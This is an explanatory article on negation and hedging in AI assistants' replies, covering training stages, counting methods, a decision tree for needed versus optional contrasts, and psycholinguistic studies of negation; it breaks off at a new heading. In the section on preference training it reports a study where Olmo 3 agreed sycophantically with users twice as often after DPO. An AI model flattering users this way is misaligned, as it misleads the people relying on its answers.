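# Negation and hedging in AI assistants' replies: effects on users' perception, trust and wellbeing

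## Negation, hedging and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often use negation to describe things and hedging to soften their claims. Negation means denying something with a word or affix such as "not", "no", "never" or "un-". Hedging means weakening commitment to a claim with expressions such as "may", "perhaps" or "I'm not sure, but". People do both all the time. The practical question is whether assistants do them in ways that help or harm their readers.

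In an invented example, a user types, "I've slept badly all week. Should I be worried?" and the assistant answers, "You're not broken. A bad week of sleep isn't a disorder, it's a signal. Cutting out afternoon coffee is not a bad place to start, and it may help within a few days." The reply contains four phrasings that need names.

| In the reply | Name | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| "You're not broken." | Reassurance by denial: comforting someone by denying a fault or danger | "Most people have weeks like this." |
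| "A bad week of sleep isn't a disorder, it's a signal." | Corrective negation: denying one description and putting another in its place | "Chronic insomnia means bad nights for three months or more." |
| "not a bad place to start" | Litotes: saying something by denying its opposite | "a good place to start" |
| "it may help within a few days" | Hedge: weakening commitment to a claim | "It will help if coffee is what keeps you awake. Try it for a week." |

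Some of these were harder to rewrite. "Not bad" could mean that the advice was good or merely acceptable, so rewriting it plainly meant choosing one. Cutting the denied half of the corrective negation leaves "a bad week of sleep is a signal", from which the user learns almost nothing, so the plain version needed a fact that wasn't in the reply.

A denial is useful when the context has already made the denied idea a possibility. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin counterpart of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models. They give the example of an assistant telling the user of a slow computer that the bottleneck is the disk, not the processor. If the user has just reported that a faster processor made no difference, the context licenses the denial and the correction is informative. If nothing in the conversation has raised the processor,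 the denial is unlicensed, and if the answer has already ruled the processor out, it is redundant. The denied idea only has to be available in the context, even if nobody has asserted it. By that test, the user who asked "Should I be worried?" had raised the possibility of a disorder, so denying one was fair, but denying that the user was broken was not, because nobody had mentioned it.

Corrective negation has several names, and journalists mostly call it negative parallelism. *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (Il Post, 2026), an Italian news article, separates two older rhetorical figures that share the form. In epanorthosis the second term strengthens the first, as in "non bravo, bravissimo" (roughly, "not good, excellent"). In antithesis the second term replaces the first, as when Dante describes leaves as dusky, not green. Epanorthosis is the one that sounds like advertising, as in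 "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation," an example from *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026). English also has related forms without the "it's not, it's" frame. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of research papers on language technology, groups "rather than", "instead of", "X, not Y" and "not only X but Y" together because each sets an alternative aside and affirms the real claim.

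Negation and hedging overlap in what Zamaraeva and colleagues call disavowal, where a writer names a stronger or cruder claim in order to decline it. Their example of declining a stronger claim is "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", which uses a contrast to lower the status of a claim, as a hedge does. Declining a cruder claim protects the author's standing, as in "a general method rather than one calibration procedure".

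Valence framing means describing the same fact in positive or negative words. For example, the same minced beef can be labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Neither label contains a negation, and a sentence with a negation, such as "You're not broken", can have a kind message, so tone and negation can vary separately. Boosters, the opposite of hedges, strengthen commitment to a claim, as "definitely" does in "it will definitely help".

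A "may" in a reply can reflect real doubt, or it can be a routine caveat that appears however strong the evidence is. The user in the example gave no information about coffee, so nobody could know whether giving it up would help, and "may" was accurate. Changing the facts helps to distinguish the two kinds of hedge. If the user had mentioned drinking four espressos every evening, a hedge based on the evidence would have become "will probably", while a caveat that stayed at "may" would carry no information about the case. A single reply seldom shows which kind it contains, because the difference lies in how the wording varies across many questions. The distinction also limits how far a reply can be simplified, because changing "may help" to "will help" makes the sentence less accurate when the doubt is real. The version in the table keeps the doubt and includes the reason for it.

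### Why the phrasing drew attention in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the British magazine Prospect's *Only chatbots use em dashes—or do they?* (2025) presented the em dash as the main example of chatbots' distinctive voice. Over the following year, corrective negation took over that role. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that the financial magazine Barron's found it in 208 documents from large US companies in 2025, up from 49 in 2023. Readers of the horror novel *Shy Girl* cited lines such as "No bag, no things, no armor, just me" as evidence of AI authorship; the publisher withdrew the book, though its author denied using AI to write it. In July 2026, The Atlantic's *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) brought these cases together and included a response from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Laurentia Romaniuk,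 a product manager for model behaviour there, acknowledged that ChatGPT uses the construction too often, which can make it feel formulaic. She called it "contrastive phrasing" and said the company was working to broaden the chatbot's repertoire. She made no statement about harm to readers, and the article left the cause open. Il Post covered the subject within days, and in August the Chinese site Huxiu's *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (2026) made the same complaint about Mandarin. It describes a tired user who asks whether skipping the gym causes muscle loss, and a chatbot that replies instead that the user is not lazy and the body needs rest.

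### How developers make an assistant

An assistant learns its writing style over several stages of training. The large companies keep most details of these stages private, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model also picks up patterns of grammar and style, as an explainer from McGill University points out, so it can use whatever phrasing is common in the text. The resulting base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement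 Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces "George W. Bush" and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model's output more like conversation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how developers train the model on prompts paired with example replies, still by next-token prediction, so that it learns to follow instructions and format its answers. The example replies often come from other models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), about 2.3 million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step came from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A verbal habit can therefore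 pass from one model to the next before the training stage that compares replies.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is an obvious place to look for the origin of a stock phrase. Developers produce and use these judgments in several ways.

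Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the standard design, if replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supplied the judgments.

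Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Any feature that is more common in the chosen replies can also become more common in the assistant's replies, whether or not the rater cared about it.

An LLM judge is a large language model that uses written criteria to score one or more replies or to pick the better one. GPT-4 judged the replies in UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 pairs, while people judged those in the smaller HelpSteer collections. The criteria can cover hedging. Under UltraFeedback's definition of honesty, as quoted by Zamaraeva and colleagues, models should know the limits of their knowledge and "express uncertainty towards the given problem". A judge given only one reply can detect an expression of uncertainty,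 but it can't check whether the model would have added the same caveat when answering an easy question.

Sometimes developers label one reply as better without anyone comparing the two texts. Olmo 3's chat model went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, developers took the chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with its user more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced a lower rate of such agreement than training only on the large-versus-small pairs.

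Many recent models, including Olmo 3, then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks the answer to a problem, for example in mathematics. The rule gives no credit for how well the response is written. The stages after pretraining are all short by comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 spent about 47 days in pretraining and its extensions, and about nine days in all later stages.

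### Four outcomes for the reader

A rater who marks one reply as better is making an immediate judgment. Users' interests go beyond what that judgment captures, and four outcomes are easy to confuse.

Understanding is what the reader takes the text to mean. A researcher can test it by asking, for example, whether a user who reads that cutting out coffee is "not a bad place to start" thinks the advice is good or only tolerable. Understanding also includes speed and memory, since a reader may need longer to process a denial or may later recall the denied idea.

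A reader's opinion of the writer can change while their understanding of the text stays the same. A user may find an assistant's reply warm, competent, evasive or mechanical. Fortune (2025) reported a Cornell University study of work chats in which people sent replies suggested by an AI. Trust often improved, which the report attributed to the more positive language. Yet people who suspected that a colleague was sending AI-generated messages thought the colleague less collaborative. Beliefs about who wrote a text can therefore counteract the effect of its wording, so an experiment on phrasing has to hold those beliefs constant. Press coverage tends to conflate opinion of the writer with understanding of the text. Liebergall treats "it's not X, it's Y" as a telltale sign of AI authorship, which concerns the writer's image, and then adds that studies show the phrasing can direct the brain to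 the wrong thing, which concerns comprehension.

Whether a caveat signals real doubt or is merely routine affects how well users rely on an assistant's answers. Reliance is how far a user acts on an answer. It is appropriate when users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so more reliance is an improvement only where the answers are right. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers and eight are correct. A user who accepts them all acts on two mistakes. A user made wary by blanket caveats might reject five, losing four correct answers to avoid one wrong one. If the assistant hedged only on the two wrong answers, and the user heeded those hedges, the user would judge all ten correctly.

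Wellbeing is how the reader fares over time in mood, worry, sleep and relationships with other people. A user who reads "You're not broken" may feel better that evening. Only a study that follows people over time can establish whether the same user is better off after three months of such replies, or has started to wonder about being broken.

To attribute any of these outcomes to phrasing, a researcher needs a minimal pair, meaning two texts that are identical except for the feature under test. Such pairs are harder to build than they look. Peng and colleagues compared the original "not X, but Y" with a version that reversed the order and another that kept only Y, but cutting X also shortens the text and removes some of its content. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted "rather than" clauses to see how reward models would score the result, so they added a third version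 with a clause of equal length that contained no contrast.

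## How to count these phrasings and judge whether each was needed

Before testing how a phrasing affects readers, a researcher needs to know how often assistants use it and how often they had a reason to. The researcher first collects replies and comparable human texts, then writes search patterns for the phrasing, checks a sample of the matches by hand, and divides the number of matches by the length of the text. Finally, someone reads each use in context and judges what purpose it served.

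### Choosing replies and a human comparison

Real conversations are the best material but the hardest to get, because companies keep them private. The Washington Post used public ones for *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations* (2025). According to the method note quoted in *chatgpt usage*, the newspaper downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive and focused on the 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. Chats that become public may be funnier, stranger or more successful than ordinary ones, so counts based on them may not apply to everyday use.

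The alternative is to send every model the same prompts, which makes the models comparable. Peng and colleagues took 1,061 Chinese prompts from four public test sets and collected 5,285 usable answers from five commercial models. But each prompt was a single message, so the answers provide little evidence of how the models would reply in the tenth turn of a conversation with someone upset.

The human texts should match the replies in genre. Dolan describes a preprint with early signs that models overuse epanorthosis in some genres and underuse it in others, and an average over all genres could hide both. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human web articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. The human articles all predate ChatGPT, which keeps machine-written text out of the human sample. Every model received one fixed prompt, which, according to Franzen (2026)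 in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, did not specifically tell them to imitate human authors or avoid known habits.

Zamaraeva and colleagues matched generated texts to human-written ones more closely. They gave three GPT models the titles and abstracts of 400 published research papers, half from 2019 and half from 2026, and asked for the full paper each time. They also kept "rather than" and similar contrasts out of their instructions, because a model might have copied them.

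The human texts in the Mandarin study match the models' output less closely. They combine medical answers from an online community, examination solutions, student essays and role-played travel dialogue, all of them responses to different prompts from the ones the models received. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

### Search patterns and their errors

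A search pattern, usually a regular expression, finds strings such as "not" followed a few words later by "but". "Rather than" is easy to find this way. Corrective negation is harder, because a sentence like "I did not call, but she came anyway" fits the pattern without correcting anything. A pattern that matches "you're not" to find reassurance by denial also matches "you're not logged in". A pattern for "it's not X, it's Y" within one sentence misses "This isn't a disorder. It's a signal."

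A researcher can estimate a pattern's precision, the share of its matches that are real uses, by reading a random sample of matches. Estimating recall, the share of real uses that the pattern finds, takes more work because someone has to read whole replies and mark every use. The estimated number of real uses is matches × precision ÷ recall.

Zamaraeva and colleagues had a GPT model judge 50 random matches for each pattern in each of two collections of language technology papers, 4,744 from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. People rechecked 20 matches per collection for the two least reliable patterns and largely agreed with the model. The last column below compares the two years after multiplying each rate by its precision.

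| Pattern | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 | Precision, 2019 and 2026 | 2026 rate ÷ 2019 rate | Same, corrected for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 100%, 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 38%, 94% | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 | 100%, 98% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 | 58%, 84% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
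| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 100%, 98% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 | 100%, 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Correcting for false matches matters most for "X, not Y". Most matches in the 2019 papers were false, often because a comma came before "not" by chance in text extracted from PDF files. The measured rise is fourfold before correction and tenfold after it, the steepest in the table. The size of the correction is uncertain. When people checked 20 matches from each year, they judged 35% of the 2019 matches and 75% of the later ones to be correct, which gives a rise of about ninefold.

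The growth is concentrated in two forms of contrast. It was not a general rise, because "instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common.

Nobody estimated recall for these patterns, and a change in recall can look like a change in style. If a developer's new model uses a full stop where the old one used a comma, a pattern that matches only within a sentence will count fewer of these phrasings, even though readers see just as many. In the Mandarin count, Peng and colleagues' pattern for model answers required a comma before "but", while their human count also included forms without a comma and forms that ran across two sentences. This difference probably makes the reported gap between models and humans too small.

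### Share of replies and density

Two figures describe frequency:

- Share = replies with at least one use ÷ all replies
- Density = 1,000 × total uses ÷ total words

Suppose a pattern for corrective negation produces 40 matches in 200 replies totalling 60,000 words. A reader checks the matches and finds 30 real uses, a precision of 75%. The density is 1,000 × 40 × 0.75 ÷ 60,000, or 0.5 real uses per 1,000 words. At that density, someone who reads two 300-word replies a day will see the construction about twice a week. If the 30 uses fall in 20 of the replies, the share of replies containing the construction is 10%.

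Density equals 1,000 × share × uses per affected reply ÷ average length. Here that is 1,000 × 0.10 × 1.5 ÷ 300, which again gives 0.5. Density can rise because more replies contain the phrase, because affected replies repeat it more often, or because replies are shorter, so developers need all three components to explain a change.

Raw counts per document mislead when documents change length. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' collections, the average paper used "rather than" 0.65 times in 2019 and 8.0 times in 2026, a twelvefold rise. The rise per 1,000 words was about sevenfold, because the 2026 papers were 67% longer. The share of papers with at least one use rose from 36% to 94%, so this measure has little room left to show further growth.

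### How often models and people use these contrasts

Peng and colleagues measured density per 10,000 Chinese characters. The share column below averages over their four test sets, and the density columns average over four kinds of task that the human texts also covered.

| Source | Share of answers with "not X but Y" | Uses per 10,000 characters | Multiple of human density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23.5% | 8.68 | 9.2 |
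| Qwen | 34.2% | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| GPT | 31.6% | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Gemini | 17.0% | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GLM | 11.8% | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| Human texts | – | 0.94 | 1 |

GPT used the construction in more of its answers than DeepSeek did, but DeepSeek used it more often for a given length of text. A user who sees one answer a day might notice it first in GPT's answers, while one who reads long stretches of text might notice it first in DeepSeek's.

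The multiples depend on a human density based on only 38 occurrences in 572,412 characters. If the occurrences are independent, a count of 38 is compatible with a true expected count between about 27 and 52. At the upper end, GLM's multiple falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 and DeepSeek's from 9.2 to about 6.7. The multiples also depend on how the human texts are averaged. Professional tasks make up a quarter of the human average and contributed two occurrences. Pooling all eight kinds of human text, four of which contained no occurrences, lowers the human density to 0.66 and would raise every multiple by about 40%. All five models still exceed people after these adjustments, but the exact multiples are imprecise.

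The clearest English figures for models are rates of "rather than" per 1,000 words in research papers that models drafted from real titles and abstracts. Research papers are very different from chat.

| Author of the paper | Drafted from 2019 papers | Drafted from 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Published originals, GPT comparison | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
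| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Published originals, Claude comparison | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The GPT rows are based on 200 papers from each period and the Claude rows on 45 or 46. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used the phrase about as rarely as the 2019 papers did, so heavy use isn't a fixed property of language models. The published papers from 2026 use it at almost exactly the Claude rate. We would expect this if many authors wrote with an assistant, but a count can't establish who wrote what. The similar rates make the 2026 papers a poor human reference, because a model compared with them would appear not to overuse the phrase.

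Zamaraeva and colleagues also had each model revise its draft in response to a critical review. For the papers based on 2019 originals, GPT-6-sol's rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, while its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Counting only "rather than" would have suggested an improvement, even though the combined rate rose. A search therefore needs patterns for all the phrasings that can serve the same purpose.

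Pangram, which makes an AI detector, searches tens of millions of human and AI-generated documents for phrases that are more common in the AI text. According to Oremus, the company estimates that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing.

Druck found a much higher figure, with GPT-6 Astra using "corrective framing" 12 times as often as the human writers of articles on the same topics. The category is also much wider. It includes "rather than", "not just" and, as Zamaraeva and colleagues point out, "does not", which is often an ordinary negation. The threefold and twelvefold figures can both be right because they are based on different phrases in different texts, but neither can be used as a general estimate of how much more often assistants use contrasts than people do.

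Very large multiples need particular care. Graphite's October update, *AI Tells* (2026), gives Claude Opus 5.5 multiples of 32 for "rather than simply", 13 for "not only about" and 98 for the frame "is more than a _ it", where the blank stands for up to three words. A multiple of 98 usually means that people almost never use the phrase. Graphite compared only frames that appeared in at least 120 articles by any one model or by the human writers. A frame that only just met that threshold in the model's articles could reach a multiple that large with one or two human uses, and one more human use would cut it by a half or a third. Such figures help to identify a model's habits, but density matters more for the effect on readers because it measures how often they encounter the phrase.

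### Judging whether a use was needed

A high density doesn't show that the uses were bad, since an assistant whose users hold many misconceptions ought to correct many of them. Peng and colleagues therefore built a decision tree that sorts each use by its function. An annotator reads the prompt and the whole answer, works out what X and Y are and what question the passage is addressing, and then applies a series of tests. The first test that the use fails decides its label. The table uses their example of the slow computer whose bottleneck is the disk, not the processor, with cases added for the first two tests.

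| Test, in order | A case that fails | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the correction sound? It must be true, attribute no view to someone who doesn't hold it, and leave the passage intelligible. | The processor really is the bottleneck. | Defective |
| Do X and Y form a rejection and its replacement? | "The problem is not the processor, but do back up your files." | Optional |
| Does something in the context, apart from the sentence itself, make X a live alternative? | Nothing has raised the processor. | Optional: unlicensed |
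| Does rejecting X add anything? | The answer has already ruled the processor out. | Optional: redundant |

A use is substantive if it passes every test. The correction about the disk, for example, is substantive when the user has already tried a faster processor and it didn't help. A use is "optional" if it is correct but unneeded, so an editor could cut the denied half without losing any information the reader lacked.

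Two of the sports texts in the study show why the third test matters. In a victory speech, a swimmer with a history of injury says that what came to mind was "not the moment I touched the wall" but the mornings of the past years. Listeners might expect a new champion to think of the finish, so the context supplies the alternative. A commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title says that he is champion "not because he finally won" but because two decades of effort had earned him redemption. Nobody had claimed that the title was only about winning, and the sentence introduces that view only to dismiss it.

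Peng and colleagues applied the tree to 307 uses from the model answers and 33 from the human texts, after leaving out five human uses that were quotations or remarks about wording.

| Function | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| – of which unlicensed | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| – of which redundant | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

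The 1.3% consists of four uses, two that contradicted the facts and two that misattributed a view. An evaluation that checked only for errors would have passed nearly every use. The common faults were correcting something nobody had in mind and repeating a point already made. Half of the redundant uses came in roughly the last 14% of the answer, and about a third followed a phrase that introduces a summary. A developer looking for unneeded uses could start with closing paragraphs.

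Multiplying density by the share of uses that serve each function gives a fuller comparison. If GPT's uses divided in the same proportions as the whole sample, GPT made about 1.1 unlicensed corrections per 10,000 characters, ten times the human rate of about 0.11, and about 2.1 substantive ones, compared with 0.6 for people. An assistant that dropped every optional use would therefore still correct more often than the human texts did, perhaps because its prompts required more explanation. This makes the human density a doubtful target, since matching it could mean removing corrections that users needed.

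The difference in function is less certain than the difference in frequency. With only 33 human uses, the optional share among them could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and the top of that range is just below the models' share. The two groups were also labelled differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model uses and people audited its labels, whereas Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled the human uses without that audit. The 307 uses came from selected answers, so they don't give a precise estimate for all the models' output.

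Judges also disagree about whether a phrasing was needed. Two annotators trained in linguistics independently labelled the same 100 uses as substantive, optional or defective, and agreed on 77. Two people guessing at random in the proportions found in the model sample would have agreed on about half. The annotators agreed on 66 when they also had to name the test that failed. Anyone using the tree should have at least two people label each use, and should treat a difference of a few percentage points between two models as noise.

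Peng and colleagues designed the tree to carry over to English, but it has been tested only in Mandarin. English annotators might disagree about the sleep example. When a user asks "Should I be worried?" and the assistant replies "A bad week of sleep isn't a disorder, it's a signal", one annotator could call the negation substantive because it rejects a live alternative and answers the question. Another could stop at the second test, objecting that "signal" doesn't replace "disorder" because a symptom can be both. Neither label would show that "a signal" tells the user almost nothing, because the tests cover only whether X needed rejecting. Annotators who care about informativeness have to add a separate question about Y.

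A contrast's function can also be what it does for the writer. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two language models classify uses of "rather than" and counted a use as a disavowal only when both labelled it one. They found none among 40 uses from the 2019 papers or 46 from GPT-4o. Disavowals made up 11% of uses in the 2026 papers, 15% in GPT-6-sol's writing and 28% in GPT-5.6-sol's. In a separate comparison, disavowals rose from 11% of uses in Claude's first drafts to 23% in its revisions after a critical review. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a model responds to criticism for overclaiming by naming larger claims and disclaiming them. Two of the researchers also labelled the uses that annoyed them. Those labels record readers' reactions, which may not match whether a use was needed.

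### Counting hedges

Researchers usually count hedges with a word list. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) applied one to assistants' explanations of who was at fault in personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. The list has confidence markers, or boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", and uncertainty markers such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". The score is the number of confidence markers minus the number of uncertainty markers, per 100 words. A 200-word explanation with one "clearly" and three uses of "perhaps" scores (1 − 3) ÷ 2, or −1.

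Subtracting one density from the other loses information, because a text with five boosters and five hedges scores zero, the same as a text with neither. Reporting the two densities separately avoids this.

Hedging words themselves are harder to count because some have more than one use. "May" expresses doubt in "it may help" and permission in "you may return it within 30 days". "Appears" is a hedge in "the lump appears harmless" and a plain verb in "the menu appears on the left". A word list counts "clearly" as a booster even in "it's not clearly better", where it is part of a hedge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced such errors by restricting their list to cues that worked reliably in their texts, which favours precision at the expense of recall. A short list misses "it depends", "in some people", "early studies suggest" and "about a 60% chance". It also misses conditions such as "if coffee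 is what keeps you awake", which can express doubt more exactly than "may". A single "may" before a list of five claims can soften all of them but is counted only once.

A list built for one kind of text can therefore fail in another, so the matches need checking by hand, as they do for negation. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Graphite data, describes "may provide" and "can provide" as softeners that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100 times as often as people. But "can provide" often states an ability, as in "solar panels can provide power during an outage", and does not weaken the claim. The count shows that the model favors the two phrases, but finding out how much of that use is hedging would require reading the sentences.

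Even a perfect count of hedges doesn't show whether the doubt was real. For hedges, the equivalent of the decision tree is to compare them with the facts. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges on 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, it hedges on half of each, so the hedges don help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. If a second assistant with the same score hedges on 8 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, the rates are 10% and 80%, and its hedges are a useful warning. The second assistant hedges about half as often as the first, but the totals alone wouldn't show which was better.

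Many questions, including the moral ones in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, have no answer key, but a reader can look for signs that the doubt could have changed the answer. The researchers had two people read 100 reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before answering, and look for places where the model checked its conclusion. The readers separated checks that could have changed the verdict from surface hedging that reconsidered nothing, and they agreed on 89.5% of those judgments. This distinction is probably harder to draw in finished replies, which spell out less than reasoning traces do.

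## How readers process a negated sentence

Readers usually take longer over "the door is not open" than over "the door is closed", although both describe the same door. Since about 1960, psychologists have studied where the extra time comes from and what readers remember afterwards. Both questions matter to someone judging an assistant's replies, but the experiments in this section all used short texts written by researchers, not replies from an assistant.

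### The extra time a denial takes

Peter Wason timed people as they judged statements such as "Seven is not an even number" and found that they took longer to judge negative statements than affirmative ones. In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase proposed a model of the steps involved. In their sentence-picture verification task, a person reads a sentence about two symbols, looks at a picture of one above the other, and presses a button for true or false.

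In the model described in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures* (Cheng and Huang, 1980), the reader splits the sentence into an inner statement about position and an outer marker, either affirmative or negative. The reader represents the picture in the same format, always with an affirmative marker. The reader then compares the two inner statements, followed by the two markers, keeping a provisional answer that starts as "true". Each mismatch reverses the answer and takes time. Negative sentences also take longer to encode.

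Suppose the picture shows a star above a plus sign.

| Step | "The plus isn't above the star" | "The star isn't above the plus" |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the sentence | not (plus above star) | not (star above plus) |
| Encode the picture | star above plus | star above plus |
| Compare positions | Mismatch: "true" becomes "false" | Match: stays "true" |
| Compare markers | Mismatch: "false" becomes "true" | Mismatch: "true" becomes "false" |
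| Answer | True, after two flips | False, after one flip |

The model therefore predicts that people take longer to confirm a true negated sentence than to reject a false one. It predicts the reverse for affirmative sentences, because these need one flip when false and none when true.

MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, tested 70 students and timed how long they took to read a sentence separately from how long they took to check it against a picture. Students read the sentence for as long as they needed, pressed a key, and saw the picture half a second later.

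| Sentence | Time to read it | Time to judge the picture, sentence true | Time to judge the picture, sentence false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,575 ms | 773 ms | 972 ms |
| Negative | 2,203 ms | 1,172 ms | 1,195 ms |

The students took 628 milliseconds (40%) longer to read a denial, and then took longer over the picture as well. Their error rate on true sentences rose from 7.0% to 13.2%. But they judged true denials slightly faster than false ones, which the model doesn't predict. Some students may have already turned "the plus isn't above the star" into "the star is above the plus" before the picture appeared, since there were only two possible arrangements. MacLeod and colleagues also found a smaller group of students, with higher scores for spatial ability, whose times suggested that they were comparing mental pictures. How much harder a denial is to process therefore depends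 partly on how the reader does the task.

Part of the delay could be the time it takes to read an extra word. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, removed that difference by printing some affirmative descriptions on a red background and telling participants to treat anything on red as false. Participants still took longer over the descriptions on red than over the same words on black.

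The true-or-false task may also cause some of the delay. Cheng and Huang tested students in Taiwan on Chinese sentences, and in their first experiment negation added about 250 milliseconds. In a later experiment, they grouped the sentences by type so that participants could tell which kind was coming. This reduced the extra time for judging a mismatch between sentence and picture, but hardly changed the extra time for negation. Cheng and Huang concluded that people have to suppress a response when they verify a negated sentence. Someone reading a chatbot's reply doesn't have to give a true-or-false response, so that part of the delay might disappear.

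Denials would slow users of assistants very little, even at 628 milliseconds each. DeepSeek had the highest rate of "not X but Y" in Peng and colleagues' Mandarin count, and at that rate a 1,000-character answer would take only about half a second longer to read. If the phrasing does harm, it more likely does so by affecting what readers take in and remember.

### Whether readers first represent the denied idea

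According to the two-step account, a reader of "The door was not open" first represents an open door and only then a closed one. Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006) tested this in *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates*. Participants read sentences about objects that could be in one of two states, such as an open or closed door, and named the object in a picture shown 750 or 1,500 milliseconds after each sentence. After affirmative sentences, people named the object faster at the shorter delay if the picture matched the description, but after negated sentences, a picture of the actual state (the closed door) sped up naming only at the longer delay.

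That timing fits the two-step account but doesn't prove that readers thought of an open door before a closed one. *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) explains more direct evidence from a 2024 experiment by Zuanazzi and colleagues. Participants read phrases such as "not good" and "really good" and moved a mouse along a scale to show what each meant. With "not", they responded more slowly and briefly wavered between directions. In recordings of brain activity, the response to "good" after "not" was more like the response to "really good" than to "really bad". The affirmative meaning was evidently active for a time, even though "good" has an obvious opposite. However, the phrases had no conversation around them, and context matters a great deal.

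Probe-word experiments measure how available a word is just after someone reads a sentence. In 1989 Maryellen MacDonald and Marcel Just had people read sentences such as one about a woman who bakes some bread but no cookies, then timed their responses to a single word. People responded more slowly to a negated noun than to one that was not negated. Mayo and colleagues point out that negation did not have this effect on associated words, so "no bread" made "bread" less available but not "butter".

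This result is compatible with the two-step account, because "bread" can be less active after "no bread" than after "some bread" and still more active than if nobody had mentioned it. A developer deciding whether to cut a denial needs the comparison with no mention at all, because cutting the denial also removes the denied word.

Kaup and Zwaan (2003), in *Effects of Negation and Situational Presence on the Accessibility of Text Information*, tested the effects of a sentence's wording separately from those of the scene it describes. Their stories mentioned a colour either inside or outside a negation, and the colour was either present in the scene or absent. A colour inside a negation can still be present, as when someone wishes a friend weren't wearing her pink dress. Half a second after the sentence, the availability of the colour word depended on whether it had appeared inside a negation.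 After a second and a half, it depended on whether the colour was present in the scene.

### When the denial answers a live question

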